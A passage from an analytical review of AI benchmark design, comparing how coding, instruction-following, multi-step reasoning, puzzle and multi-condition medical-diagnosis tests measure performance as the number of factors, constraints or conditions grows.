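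Li and colleagues then rearranged the projects to spread the same information over more files, without changing what the programs did. They replaced direct links between files with chains of four intermediate links, hid the file to be fixed among similar-looking decoys, and moved fixed values into separate files. Across eight models, the average share of tasks solved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files opened per task rose from five to about 13. This supports the view that the original scores depended on having the necessary information close together. But real programmers seldom add decoys, so the drop may not be the same size in ordinary projects with many files.

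File counts can also exaggerate complexity. *SWE-Proof* (2026) compares SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro using formal specifications, which state precisely what the corrected code must do. Pro fixes change an average of 3.4 files, against 1.25 in Verified, but under one of the paper's verification tools their specifications describe slightly fewer functions, 1.22 against 1.41. This is usually because a Pro fix makes one change in behaviour that requires matching edits in many places. Each place is a factor, because missing one can break the program. But they all follow from the same decision, so failures on them will probably overlap, and the product baseline would be too pessimistic.

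Many requests to coding agents have no obvious file count. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that programmers had agreed to share. Requests to explain existing code made up 18.2% of prompts, routine operations with the version-control system Git 12.6%, and requests for new code 12.1%. These users were early adopters and may not be typical, but a benchmark of only repairs would miss much of what they asked for.

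Real requests also tend to include less information. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) analysed 718 opening requests from the same source. In 88% of them, the user gave only a statement of the problem, sometimes with minor context such as a link. Only 7% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Pro were that sparse. When Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 points, although the correct fixes were the same. A benchmark can therefore overstate success even if its file counts match those of real work.

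### Contract clauses

A legal test in which a model identifies the type of a single contract clause has a factor count of one by design. The equivalent count for real work would be the number of clauses a lawyer has to combine to answer a client's question.

Counting cross-references would give only a rough idea of how many clauses an answer depends on. Many references are routine and don't affect the question at hand. A count can also miss connections, since a defined term such as "Confidential Information" can link two clauses that don't cite each other. Classification tests are plausibly simpler than contract review, but measuring the gap would require lawyers' questions about actual contracts and a record of which clauses each answer depended on.

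### How few benchmarks use real tasks

Designers rarely start from real work, which makes these mismatches less surprising. Bean and colleagues studied construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. Their 29 expert reviewers examined papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer someone's question. About 32% used partly real tasks, such as shopping requests from real people on an imitation website, and 37% used representative tasks, such as exam questions. About 41% used constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. The groups overlap because a benchmark can contain several kinds of task. Reviewers who coded the same papers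 agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

Medical studies also rarely test AI on real cases. Normand and colleagues cite a systematic review in which only 5% of studies of language models in healthcare used real patient data. A review of AI in medication safety found just one study that tested a system in a real clinical setting.

A benchmark built from real tasks may not have a realistic mix of simple and complex cases. The original SWE-bench consists of real software issues, but most of its fixes change only one file. Constructed tasks can also be complex, as IFScale shows. But designers who invent cases or take them from an exam have to choose how many factors the cases contain, and they can't check that choice without a count from real work. Only 31.2% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

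## Experiments that add instructions one at a time

Instructions to a language model are easier to control than the details of a medical test case. Adding a second illness to a case also changes the symptoms, and an expert then has to work out the new right answer. With instructions, a researcher can ask for a short essay about volcanoes, then for the same essay in exactly five sentences, then for five sentences with no digits. The rest of the prompt stays the same, and a short program can count the sentences and look for digits.

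Checking by program matters because AI models can be lenient when judging responses against long lists of requirements. Kutomanov cites a test by Harada and colleagues in which a judging model accepted 65.7% of responses to prompts with ten instructions, while programs accepted 21.3%. Programs also make mistakes. In Vasileva's tests, 82% of the responses that passed a program's check for code blocks contained empty ones. But a program gives the same result every time, and researchers can inspect its rules.

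### Up to twelve constraints in one prompt

Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (August 2026), has 36 types of constraint. Some are ordinary, such as banning a word or requiring a bullet list of a certain length. Others are more like word puzzles, such as requiring the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next, or the word counts of the sentences to form a palindrome. For each k from 1 to 12, a program drew k types at random, filled in details such as the number of words, and added the resulting constraints to a request for a short text. Fifteen models each received 4,083 of these prompts, and a response passed only if it met every constraint.

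Constraints drawn at random often contradict each other, so a filter discarded the sets it could show were impossible. It blocked nine pairs of constraints, such as sentences that must grow steadily longer and sentences that must alternate between short and long. It also rejected sets with incompatible numbers, such as six sentences of at least ten words each in a text limited to 50 words. The filter rejected about 32% of sets of four constraints, 82% of sets of eight and 98% of sets of twelve.

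The longest prompts therefore use a narrow set of instruction types that rarely conflict. A prompt that passes the filter may still have no good response, because the filter's rules cover only the conflicts that Vasileva anticipated.

Vasileva kept the average difficulty of the constraints steady and divided the prompts with each number of constraints into easy, medium and hard thirds. With one constraint, models passed 94% of the easy prompts and 44% of the hard ones. With nine or more, they passed about 1.5% of each group. The order of the constraints was random, and a constraint's place in the list made almost no difference.

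Average per-constraint success closely followed a simple curve:

per-constraint success = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Vasileva fitted the curve to results from prompts with one to eight constraints. The curve then predicted the results for nine to twelve constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. At twelve constraints, models met 29% of individual constraints, but only 1.4% of responses met all twelve.

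Results differed widely between types of constraint. Models avoided a banned word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% of the time across all prompts that contained it. For the rule linking the end of each sentence to the start of the next, success was 86% alone but 30% across all prompts that contained it. Vasileva suggests that success falls most for constraints that a model must track throughout the response.

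### What the half-life measures

Vasileva summarizes each model by its "compositional half-life", the smallest number of constraints at which joint success falls below 50%. GPT-5.5 has a half-life of seven, Claude 4.7 Opus six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro four. The other twelve models are at three or below. Kimi K2.6 has a half-life of one because it met a single constraint only 48.4% of the time.

A model's half-life depends partly on its starting success rate, so it doesn't show how quickly success halves. Grok 4.1 met only 54.9% of constraints that stood alone, so its half-life is two constraints, even though its per-constraint success declined slowly. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost over a quarter of its per-constraint success with each added constraint, but its half-life is three because it started at 80.8%.

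The test settings also affect the result. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning before the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus could write 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. DeepSeek's half-life rose from three to five with a higher limit. Telling models to plan before writing made no consistent difference, but having them check and revise their responses raised joint success by up to 11.5 points. The weakest of the three models tested gained the most.

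A half-life can grow quickly as models improve. With no load effect and independent failures, a model that met each constraint 90% of the time would have a half-life of seven, and one that met each constraint 99% of the time would have a half-life of 69. GPT-5.2 has a half-life of two, GPT-5.4 Pro of three and GPT-5.5 of seven. Some of that gain came from fewer refusals. Of the possible prompts they failed, the two older models refused about half, and GPT-5.5 refused 17%. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus are the newest models in the test, and I would not read their half-lives as a limit for later models.

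### Whether failures are independent

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, yet models met all eight constraints about 75 times as often as they would if they met each one independently at the average rate. The table shows how much of that gap comes from pooling models with different success rates and how much comes from slight correlations between failures.

| Assumption about prompts with eight constraints | Joint success |
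|---|---|
| Every model meets 40.7% of constraints, and failures are independent | 0.08% |
| Each model has its own success rate, and failures are independent | 1.5% |
| Each model has its own success rate, and failures are slightly correlated | 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Differences in ability between the models account for about a quarter of the gap. GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of constraints at this count, which implies it would meet all of them in 17% of cases, while most of the other models would be close to zero.

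Slight correlations between failures add another 1.2 points. For each pair of constraints, Vasileva measured how often the two failed together, on a scale where zero means independence and one means they always fail together. The average was 0.067, which is weak, but eight constraints form 28 pairs. The third row applies this correlation to all 28, using the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model in which some responses are better overall than others.

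The remaining three points probably come mostly from failures that affect a whole response. A refusal breaks nearly every constraint at once, and a response that runs out of space can do the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the programs also checked its reasoning, which often broke the constraints. Its correctly tagged answers tended to meet all of them. The average correlation understates such effects because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair, which gives little weight to the few models whose failures cluster most.

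Differences in difficulty between prompts could also contribute, but only if hard constraints tend to appear together. Random draws should mostly prevent this, although the filter may not. Vasileva also calculated a baseline from the success rates of the particular constraints in each prompt. At eight constraints, the observed joint success rate was still about four points above that baseline.

That baseline is less reliable for short prompts. It gives a surplus of 26 points even for prompts with one constraint, where there is nothing to combine. This is probably because it uses success rates averaged over all constraint counts, which are much lower than the rates for constraints that appear alone.

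Failures cluster within single models too. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them individually, so it would have met all six 40% of the time if failures were independent. Its half-life of seven means that it actually met all six at least 50% of the time.

But clustering doesn't make up for the load effect. If each model had met constraints in groups of eight as often as it met them alone, and its failures had been independent, average joint success would have been 15%. The interaction penalty is therefore about nine points.

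### Tasks that a strong model has already solved

Xu and colleagues handled impossible prompts differently in their benchmark, released in November 2026. They had a strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, attempt each task up to eight times, and kept the task only if at least one response met every constraint. The 1,245 tasks that programs can check are conversations with four to ten user messages. The first message contains one constraint, later messages may add one or two more, and the final response must meet all of them.

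On the tasks that nearly all 14 models answered, average success was 33.5% with one constraint, 21.7% with two and 13.7% with three. The table covers all tasks, on which success was slightly lower.

| Number of constraints | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-constraint success | 33.4% | 40.1% | 37.6% |
| Product baseline, from success on single constraints | 33.4% | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Expected from per-constraint success at the same count | 33.4% | 17.2% | 6.2% |
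| Observed joint success | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% |

Xu and colleagues report that joint success was three points above the independent prediction with two constraints and six points above it with three. These figures match the third row. Joint success was about eight points above the product baseline in the second row in both cases, so this benchmark shows no interaction penalty.

They attribute the surplus to tasks in which every constraint is hard to meet. Of the tasks, 36% were solved by no model and 4% by all of them. But this doesn't explain why models met individual constraints more often when a task had two or three.

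The way the tasks were selected may explain it. Suppose the strong model meets a certain kind of hard constraint on 20% of attempts. It then has an 83% chance of solving a task with one such constraint within eight attempts, but only a 6% chance with three, if failures are independent. Tasks with only easy constraints would nearly always be kept, whether they had one or three. The surviving three-constraint tasks would therefore have easier constraints on average, which would hide a load effect and make the decline in joint success look too gentle. Xu and colleagues also rebalanced the surviving tasks by constraint type and conversation length, so selection may not be the only cause. They give no results for the discarded tasks, which would show how much selection matters.

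A modest load effect would be easy to miss at these constraint counts. Vasileva's curve predicts a relative drop of only 15% in per-constraint success between one constraint and three.

Conversation length is a less likely explanation for the decline, since it had no detectable effect in these tasks. Models also broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. Much longer conversations do seem to reduce accuracy. Kutomanov describes a test called SEQUOR in which accuracy fell by more than 11% over 50 turns with one constraint, and by more than 38% with several.

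Most of the open models in the main comparison answered without a reasoning stage. When Xu and colleagues turned reasoning on for Qwen3.5 27B, its success rate across all tasks rose from 22.3% to 37.6%. The absolute scores therefore depend heavily on how the models are run.

### When a new rule makes the old ones harder

An example prompt in Vasileva's paper is to write an essay on renewable energy without the letter "e". The essay cannot contain the words "renewable" or "energy", and it must meet any further constraint using only words without an "e".

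Kutomanov argued in October 2026 that most experiments of this kind change the task along with the number of instructions, because a new constraint narrows the range of responses that can satisfy the others. One example is a rule that no line of code may exceed 79 characters. Two models obeyed it 97% and 99% of the time when it was the only rule, but only 2% and 20% of the time alongside five other style rules. Such results can't show how much of the drop comes from a limit on how many rules the model can handle, and how much from a harder programming task.

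The same criticism applies to IFScale, the test with up to 500 required words. Listing the words would be easy, but IFScale rejects bare lists. The difficulty comes from fitting all the words into one coherent report, which gets harder with each added word no matter how many instructions the model can follow.

This objection could hold even if failures are only weakly correlated. Banning the letter "r" might make an acrostic harder to write in every prompt that contains both constraints, without making the two fail together more often than expected by chance. A direct test would compare success on the acrostic with and without the ban, while keeping the total number of constraints the same.

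Kutomanov tried to remove the problem by using text without meaning. The model receives a string of unrelated nouns, along with rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*". Each rule applies to a different word, so obeying one never changes what another requires. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, completed 2,958 of these tasks, each with 1 to 256 rules, and a program checked 642,430 replacements.

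With the rest of the task as light as possible, the model could handle about 37 rules before its share of correct replacements fell below 95%. Adding rules can therefore lower accuracy even when the rules don't conflict, at least in this model. The drop came at a much higher number of rules than in Vasileva's test, where newer models already struggled with eight constraints. Much of the decline in that test plausibly came from having to fit several requirements into one text.

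Even in this simple task, load depended on more than the number of rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to about 18 rules. In one comparison with eight rules, the model made about half the replacements correctly in a text of eight distinct words, but nearly all in a longer text of 64 distinct words.

These limits are also for individual replacements. If a model applied each of 37 rules once, with a 95% chance of success each time and independent failures, it would produce an error-free text only 15% of the time.

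Someone who wants a usable response has little reason to care whether the model lost track of a rule or couldn't satisfy it along with the others. Developers have more reason to care, because better recall of instructions would not help a model that keeps track of every rule but can't produce a sentence that satisfies them all.

### Constraints that the response already met

Even constraints that are easy to meet can harm performance on the main task. In January 2026, *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* introduced SustainScore to measure this effect. The researchers started with problems that a model had solved and turned features of its correct answers into constraints. If an answer used a system of equations and had 120 words, the new prompt might require both. The model then retried each problem with five such constraints, all of which its first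 answer had met.

All 21 models failed some tasks they had solved earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, solving 96.7% of the mathematics problems again, 92.6% of the coding problems and 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. The other models averaged between 64.1% and 88.5%.

Only part of this loss comes from the constraints. The researchers also reworded mathematics problems to make them as long as the constrained versions, without adding requirements. Six models solved an average of 94.6% of these again, compared with 89.4% of the constrained versions. About half of the loss therefore occurred without any constraints, although the paper calls the effect of rewording negligible. The test also uses only problems that the model had already solved, so changing the prompt can lower the score but not raise it. The five-point difference between the two versions is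 a better estimate of the harm from the constraints.

In the keyword experiment described earlier, the researchers raised the number of required words from one to 16. Success on the mathematics fell mostly over the first five words and then levelled off, rather than declining steadily. This suggests that having a few constraints matters more to the main task than having many. Some answers failed because of their presentation, such as a correct solution without its units.

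### Ordinary requests

Vasileva describes prompts with twelve constraints as a stress test, and says that real systems typically combine two to six. Prompts from GitHub average 2.28 constraints, near the bottom of that range. Test prompts differ from real ones more in the types of constraint than in the number. Researchers choose constraints because a program can check them, but people more often care about things like tone, audience and what to leave out.

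The second part of Xu and colleagues' benchmark is closer to such requests. Its 1,471 tasks include instructions to keep up a persona or to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge. Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, and three AI judges assess those that a program cannot check. The table shows averages for the 14 models.

| Criteria per task | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 | 10–14 | 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
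| Number of tasks | 215 | 526 | 470 | 236 | 24 |
| Individual criteria met | 87.1% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 88.6% | 84.2% |
| All criteria met | 75.7% | 71.7% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 28.3% |

Models met these criteria more than twice as often as the format constraints, and joint success fell much more slowly. The absolute figures are uncertain because changing the judge moved a model's score by seven points on average, though it hardly affected the ranking. Selection may have flattened this decline too, since Claude Opus 4.6 had met every criterion in each task at least once. The longer lists also belong to different requests, not the same requests with criteria added, so other differences between the tasks may have affected the results.

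On these figures, a benchmark of tasks with one to three criteria would overstate success by only four points on tasks with four to six criteria, but by 34 points on tasks with 10 to 14.

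## Experiments that join problems a model can already solve

A model may fail a complex question because it lacks one of the facts involved. Researchers can check for this by asking about each part separately before posing the whole question. If the model answers every part correctly but still gets the whole question wrong, a missing fact is a less likely explanation.

### The compositionality gap

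In a 2023 paper on questions that require several facts, Ofir Press and colleagues named this kind of failure the compositionality gap. It can be written as

compositionality gap = problems with every part right but the whole wrong ÷ all problems

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests models on 20 questions that each join two facts, such as which country Hamlet comes from and what that country's capital is. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered all 40 separate questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined ones, a gap of 40%. The product baseline is 100%, so accumulated errors on single facts cannot explain the failures. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark". The model got 14 right when the combined questions were worded differently, so the size of the gap also depends on the phrasing.

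Some researchers instead subtract the share of whole problems the model solves from the share of problems for which it solves every part. This gives a smaller figure if the model sometimes solves a whole problem despite failing one of its parts.

Another early approach was to make the problems bigger. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and two older models on multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list under a rule. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The researchers concluded that the models were matching familiar patterns of steps and had not learned a general method.

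### A choice followed by a sum

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) joins a common-sense choice to a single arithmetic operation. One item describes a garage with one power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, one leaf blower and seven screwdrivers. All the electrical items must go in a weatherproof cabinet, and the model has to say how many there are. The answer is five. Each part also has its own question. The first leaves out the quantities and asks which items belong in the cabinet, and the second names the drill, cords and leaf blower and asks for the total.

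Sixteen open models solved both parts separately in 80% of cases on average, but solved 51% of the combined problems. Multiplying each model's success rates on the two parts also gives an average of 80%, so the interaction penalty is 29 points. In about three-quarters of the failures on combined problems, the model had solved both parts separately. By the formula above, the compositionality gap is roughly 37%.

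The combined questions are about as long as the arithmetic questions, but they contain more information than the common-sense questions. This extra information might have confused the models. To test this, Alazraki and colleagues added irrelevant numbers, taken from the arithmetic part, to the common-sense questions. Most models did worse, but the drop was moderate compared with the one on the combined questions.

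People showed no such gap. Forty-five non-experts, working without calculators, solved 82.8% of the combined problems. Both parts were solved for 78.9%, but this figure pairs answers from different people because nobody answered both a combined problem and its parts. If the same people had answered both parts, they could have got both right at most 84.4% of the time, the success rate on the harder part. That is still less than two points above the result for the combined problems.

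Joining two steps doesn't always cause trouble for models either. The same 16 models had a gap of less than one point on MultiArith, whose problems have two arithmetic steps. On Bamboogle, whose questions join two facts, they got both parts right 53% of the time and the whole question right 52%. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from mixing two kinds of reasoning. In the two models they examined internally, the units active on combined problems overlapped substantially with those active on the arithmetic part, but hardly at all with those active on the common-sense part. The gap on combined problems was about as large in models trained to reason at length as in the others.

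Splitting a problem can also give away part of the solution. Another item gives the sizes of a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom and asks how many square metres of floor to mop. The correct answer counts only the kitchen, because carpets aren't mopped. Asking separately which floor to mop reveals that there is a choice to make, a hint that the combined question lacks. Some of the gap may therefore come from overlooking a relevant factor, which is also a risk in real cases, where nobody has already divided up the problem.

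### Mathematics with the intermediate answers supplied

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, used harder problems and varied how much help the model received. Their test, called OracleLadder, has 354 mathematics problems. For each problem, a strong model wrote a list of intermediate results to find, called milestones. Six models attempted each milestone separately. They then attempted the whole problem with no help, with the list of milestones, and with the list plus the correct answer to each milestone. Models had eight attempts at each of these tasks, and a task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

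Wang and colleagues define a "composition gap", which is stricter than the compositionality gap. It is the share of problems that a model never solved at any level of help, even though it solved every milestone at least once. The gap ranged from 33% to 48%, and for every model it was the largest of the study's five types of failure. Another AI model reviewed these cases and flagged 22–29% of them as grading errors, such as correct answers in a format that the grading program couldn't read. Without those cases, the range is 24–37%.

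These figures don't show how often models fail this way on mathematics in general, because the problems were selected for such failures. The researchers began with 2,000 problems and kept those that the model Qwen3-8B-Base had failed eight times despite solving every milestone at least once. That model's compositionality gap on the selected problems was 100% by design. It solved about a fifth of these problems without help when allowed to write longer answers. The other five models weren't used to select the problems, but if one model fails a problem this way, others are probably more likely to fail it too.

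The researchers did not test the final step, which turns the milestones into the answer, separately because doing so would have given the solution away. A model could therefore fail because this step is hard in itself. Their audit also found that some lists of milestones left out a necessary step.

The study's most direct evidence comes from 18 problems on which the researchers had judged another model's failures to be genuine. Given the correct answer to every milestone, Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 at least once. On one of the other two, it had solved both milestones on all eight attempts, but it still failed the whole problem all eight times when the prompt included both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved that problem on six of eight attempts, so the problem was solvable. Five of the 18 problems turned out to have faulty reference answers. Models can clearly fail to combine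 results they already have, but the study doesn't establish how often.

The experiment gives firmer evidence about what helps. A version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in mathematics solved 96 of the 354 problems without help, 123 with the list of milestones, and 140 with their answers as well. With a list from a different problem it solved only 78, so the benefit didn't come from a longer prompt. Help made a much bigger difference in a pilot with ten programming problems, where the share of attempts that passed rose from 6.5% without help to 41.2% with a list of steps and 88.8% with working code for those steps.

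### How well a model has to know the parts

Solving a milestone once in eight attempts is weak evidence that a model has mastered it. Suppose a problem has two milestones and a model solves each on 20% of attempts. With eight attempts at each, it has a 69% chance of solving both at least once. To solve the whole problem, it has to get both right in the same attempt, which happens 4% of the time, so it has a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. About half of such problems would count towards the compositionality gap, even if the model had no difficulty combining the results.

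Giving the model the milestone answers largely rules out this explanation, because the model no longer has to find them. The explanation therefore applies less to the stricter composition gap than to the selection of the problems.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, use a stricter test of whether a model can solve the parts. Their questions are about the order and timing of events and require two to eleven facts. They counted a question only if the model answered each part correctly on its own and recalled each fact correctly when asked in several different wordings. Requiring several wordings excluded 15–44% of the questions that would otherwise have counted. It lowered the models' overall failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable knowledge explained some of the failures but far from all of them.

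Three models that knew the individual facts about equally well failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-fact questions. A test of single facts would have missed this difference. The two-fact rates are imprecise because only 17 to 25 questions counted for each model. On questions grouped around six facts, all four models that knew enough of the facts to be tested failed at least two-thirds of the time. The models gave these answers without first writing out their reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let them write it out, failures fell to between a third and a fifth of the earlier rate.

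### The dispute over collapsing puzzle scores

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported that models trained to reason at length failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Near the size at which accuracy reached zero, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

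*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that these failures came mainly from the design of the tests. One of its criticisms is clearly right, because River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet models scored zero for not solving it. This invalidates the results for those puzzles, but not for smaller River Crossing puzzles or the other three puzzle types.

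The criticism about output limits is weaker. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates that writing each move takes about ten tokens. A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but most models failed before reaching nine disks, which take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut long answers short before reaching the limit. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long, but we can't tell from a few such examples how many failures had this cause.

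Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though the number of trials was small. The models could evidently express the method as code, but this doesn't show that they could carry out thousands of moves without a mistake. Which ability matters depends on the job, and a model that can run programs has little need to write out the moves itself.

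Scores can also drop suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. The table shows the chance of making no mistakes if each move has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others.

| Disks | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 127 | 511 | 2,047 | 8,191 |
| Chance of no mistakes | 97% | 88% | 60% | 13% | 0.03% |

Success in the Tower of Hanoi falls steeply because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. To show that reasoning itself gets worse, researchers would need to find that the success rate per move also falls.

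*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the River Crossing experiment using only solvable puzzles, with up to 100 pairs. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat that held three. When the boat held four, the model had little trouble, however many pairs there were. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, because boat size determined how much careful planning a puzzle needed.

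### Later tests with puzzles and simulators

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine types of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Average success fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. The researchers chose the levels separately for each type of puzzle, so where this drop occurs depends partly on how much harder they made each level. They also kept the token limit fixed as the puzzles grew and counted incomplete answers as failures, so the objection about output limits still partly applies.

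The differences between puzzles only partly fit that objection. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems, whose answers are short lists of true and false values, up to the sixth level, but it failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth. But nearly all the models failed Sudoku at every level, although a completed grid has only 81 digits. Sudoku is hard because every digit has to fit its row, column and block at once.

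Gusicuma and Freitas (2026) address more of the objections in *MechReasoner*. They used a simulator to write 1,120 questions about 18 physical mechanisms, such as electrical circuits. Each prompt describes the parts of a mechanism and the laws that govern them, then asks, for example, whether one change always leads to another. They divided each of the six question types into four groups by complexity, using measures such as the number of facts to check or possible transitions. In one example, a model has to consider 3,888 transitions.

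GPT-5.5 answered 76.1% of questions in the simplest group correctly and 38.0% in the most complex group, and it did worse on the complex group in all six question types. An ordinary program solved all 1,120 questions from the same text, so unsolvable questions do not explain the drop. GPT-5.5 gave only eight unusable answers, so those cannot explain much of it.

Length accounts for part of the decline. Across the nine models tested, the odds of a correct answer fell by 56% with each step up in complexity, or by 38% after adjustment for the length of the prompt and the expected answer. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and don't claim that complexity caused the decline.

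Accumulated errors probably account for more of it. On questions about which states of a mechanism are possible, GPT-5.5 got 98.4% of the individual judgements right but only 79.7% of the complete answers. If an answer needed 14 independent judgements at that success rate, it would be completely right 80% of the time. Harder questions of this type tend to need more judgements, so scores could fall even if the model judged each state just as accurately.

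The models couldn't use tools. An ordinary program answered every question correctly, so an AI agent that wrote and ran a similar program might answer most of them correctly. The models' scores could therefore greatly underestimate what an agent with tools can do.

### Chains and factors weighed together

In the Hamlet, garage and Tower of Hanoi problems, each step depends on earlier ones, whereas a pharmacist can check most of a drug list in any order. A model could be good at one kind of task and still fail at the other, by overlooking a pair of drugs or losing track of the steps in a long calculation.

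Dziri and colleagues measured a problem's depth, the longest chain of dependent steps, and its width, roughly the number of values a solver has to keep track of at once. Accuracy fell as the average number of steps at each level of the chain rose. But large multiplications and puzzles are usually both deep and wide, so this doesn't show whether depth or width was responsible.

Some tasks about events had the same number of facts but different structures, which allows a closer comparison. On questions grouped around four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38% of the time when it had to step forward from one event to the next, and 93% of the time when it had to rank a set of events by date. This suggests that comparing facts with one another can be harder than following a chain. However, these rates come from only 13 and 14 questions respectively, and the two tasks had similar failure rates around six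 facts.

*ChaosBench-Logic* (2026), a test of reasoning about chaotic systems, reports an even larger difference. GPT-4 correctly answered 97% of the multi-step questions, but every model scored zero on questions that combined different demands, such as following a chain of implications while ignoring a misleading comparison. A zero for every model is suspicious, however, and could mean that there were very few such questions or that the scoring was flawed.

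Having to consider several factors together doesn't always make a question harder. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) joined geographical concepts that all had to apply to the answer, and models did better on the combined questions than on the separate ones. The extra conditions probably helped by ruling out wrong answers, which an extra drug on a list seldom does.

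## Simulated patients with several conditions or drugs

To add conditions to a medical case and still know the right answer, Kesmen and colleagues merged records of single diseases.

### Building a patient with up to four conditions

Half of the cases in the *CLIMB* benchmark come from DDXPlus, whose synthetic records cover 49 conditions. The other half come from ePOCT+, a decision aid for treating children that researchers have tested in a clinical trial in Tanzania. To build a case, a program draws one to four conditions, favouring common ones and those that tend to occur together. For DDXPlus, a language model estimated which conditions tend to occur together, so the combinations may not match those in real patients.

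The program then merges the findings for each condition, such as symptoms, medical history and test results. A finding that two conditions share, such as a cough, appears once. The program starts again if the findings contradict each other, or if one of the conditions has no finding of its own. It then adds one or two unrelated complaints as distractors. The number of distractors doesn't depend on the number of conditions, so they cannot explain a decline as conditions are added. But the records do get longer. The median DDXPlus case has 15 relevant findings with one condition and 38 with four.

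Each source supplied 200 cases at each number of conditions, for 1,600 in total. Six models diagnosed every case twice, once from the full record and once by asking a simulated patient, played by another language model, up to 20 questions. Both times, the six models had a list of possible diagnoses and a reminder that the patient might have several diseases. An answer counted as correct only if it named every condition and nothing else.

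### Results from the full record

The table shows how often two of the models named the exact set of conditions from full DDXPlus records. The last row is for a logistic regression, a simple statistical program that estimates each condition's probability separately.

| Number of conditions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Product baseline for GPT-5.6 | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
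| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 76% | 23% | 4% | 0% |
| Product baseline for Gemini-3.8-Flash | 76% | 58% | 44% | 33% |
| Logistic regression | 99% | 91% | 79% | 79% |

Gemini would score 76% on a benchmark of single-condition records, but it scored 26% on an even mix of cases with one to four conditions.

The regression shows that most of the records contain enough information to identify the full set. It had a large advantage over the language models because it was trained on about 80,000 cases produced by the same program. Even so, its success with four conditions was well below its product baseline of about 98%. The regression cannot be distracted as a language model might be, so merging the records must have made the cases themselves harder. A finding that points clearly to one condition in a simple record may have several possible explanations in a merged one.

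Kesmen and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level, which probably lowered the language models' absolute scores. They justify this by citing evidence that reasoning does not prevent losses of accuracy in long conversations. That justification is weaker for the full-record test, which involves no conversation. Reasoning helped one model considerably in the instruction tests by Xu and colleagues.

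### Why the baseline is misleading here

The cases from ePOCT+ cast doubt on the table's apparent finding that Gemini has a large interaction penalty and GPT-5.6 has none. On these cases, all six models did better with two conditions than the product baseline predicts, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash named the exact set more often with two conditions (21%) than with one (14%).

A model can fail a single-condition case by missing the condition, or by naming it and adding a wrong one. On DDXPlus, the six models named the right condition in 89% of single-condition cases on average, but named it alone in only 34%. They typically returned about two diagnoses. Squaring the 34% treats the extra diagnosis as a mistake the model could make again with each added condition. But a model that tends to name two diagnoses will usually fail when there is one condition, and may do better when there are two.

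Looking only at answers with the right number of diagnoses reduces this problem. The figures below are for all six models with the full DDXPlus record.

| Number of conditions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the right number of diagnoses | 41% | 28% | 19% | 14% |
| Exact set, among those answers | 84% | 47% | 22% | 7% |
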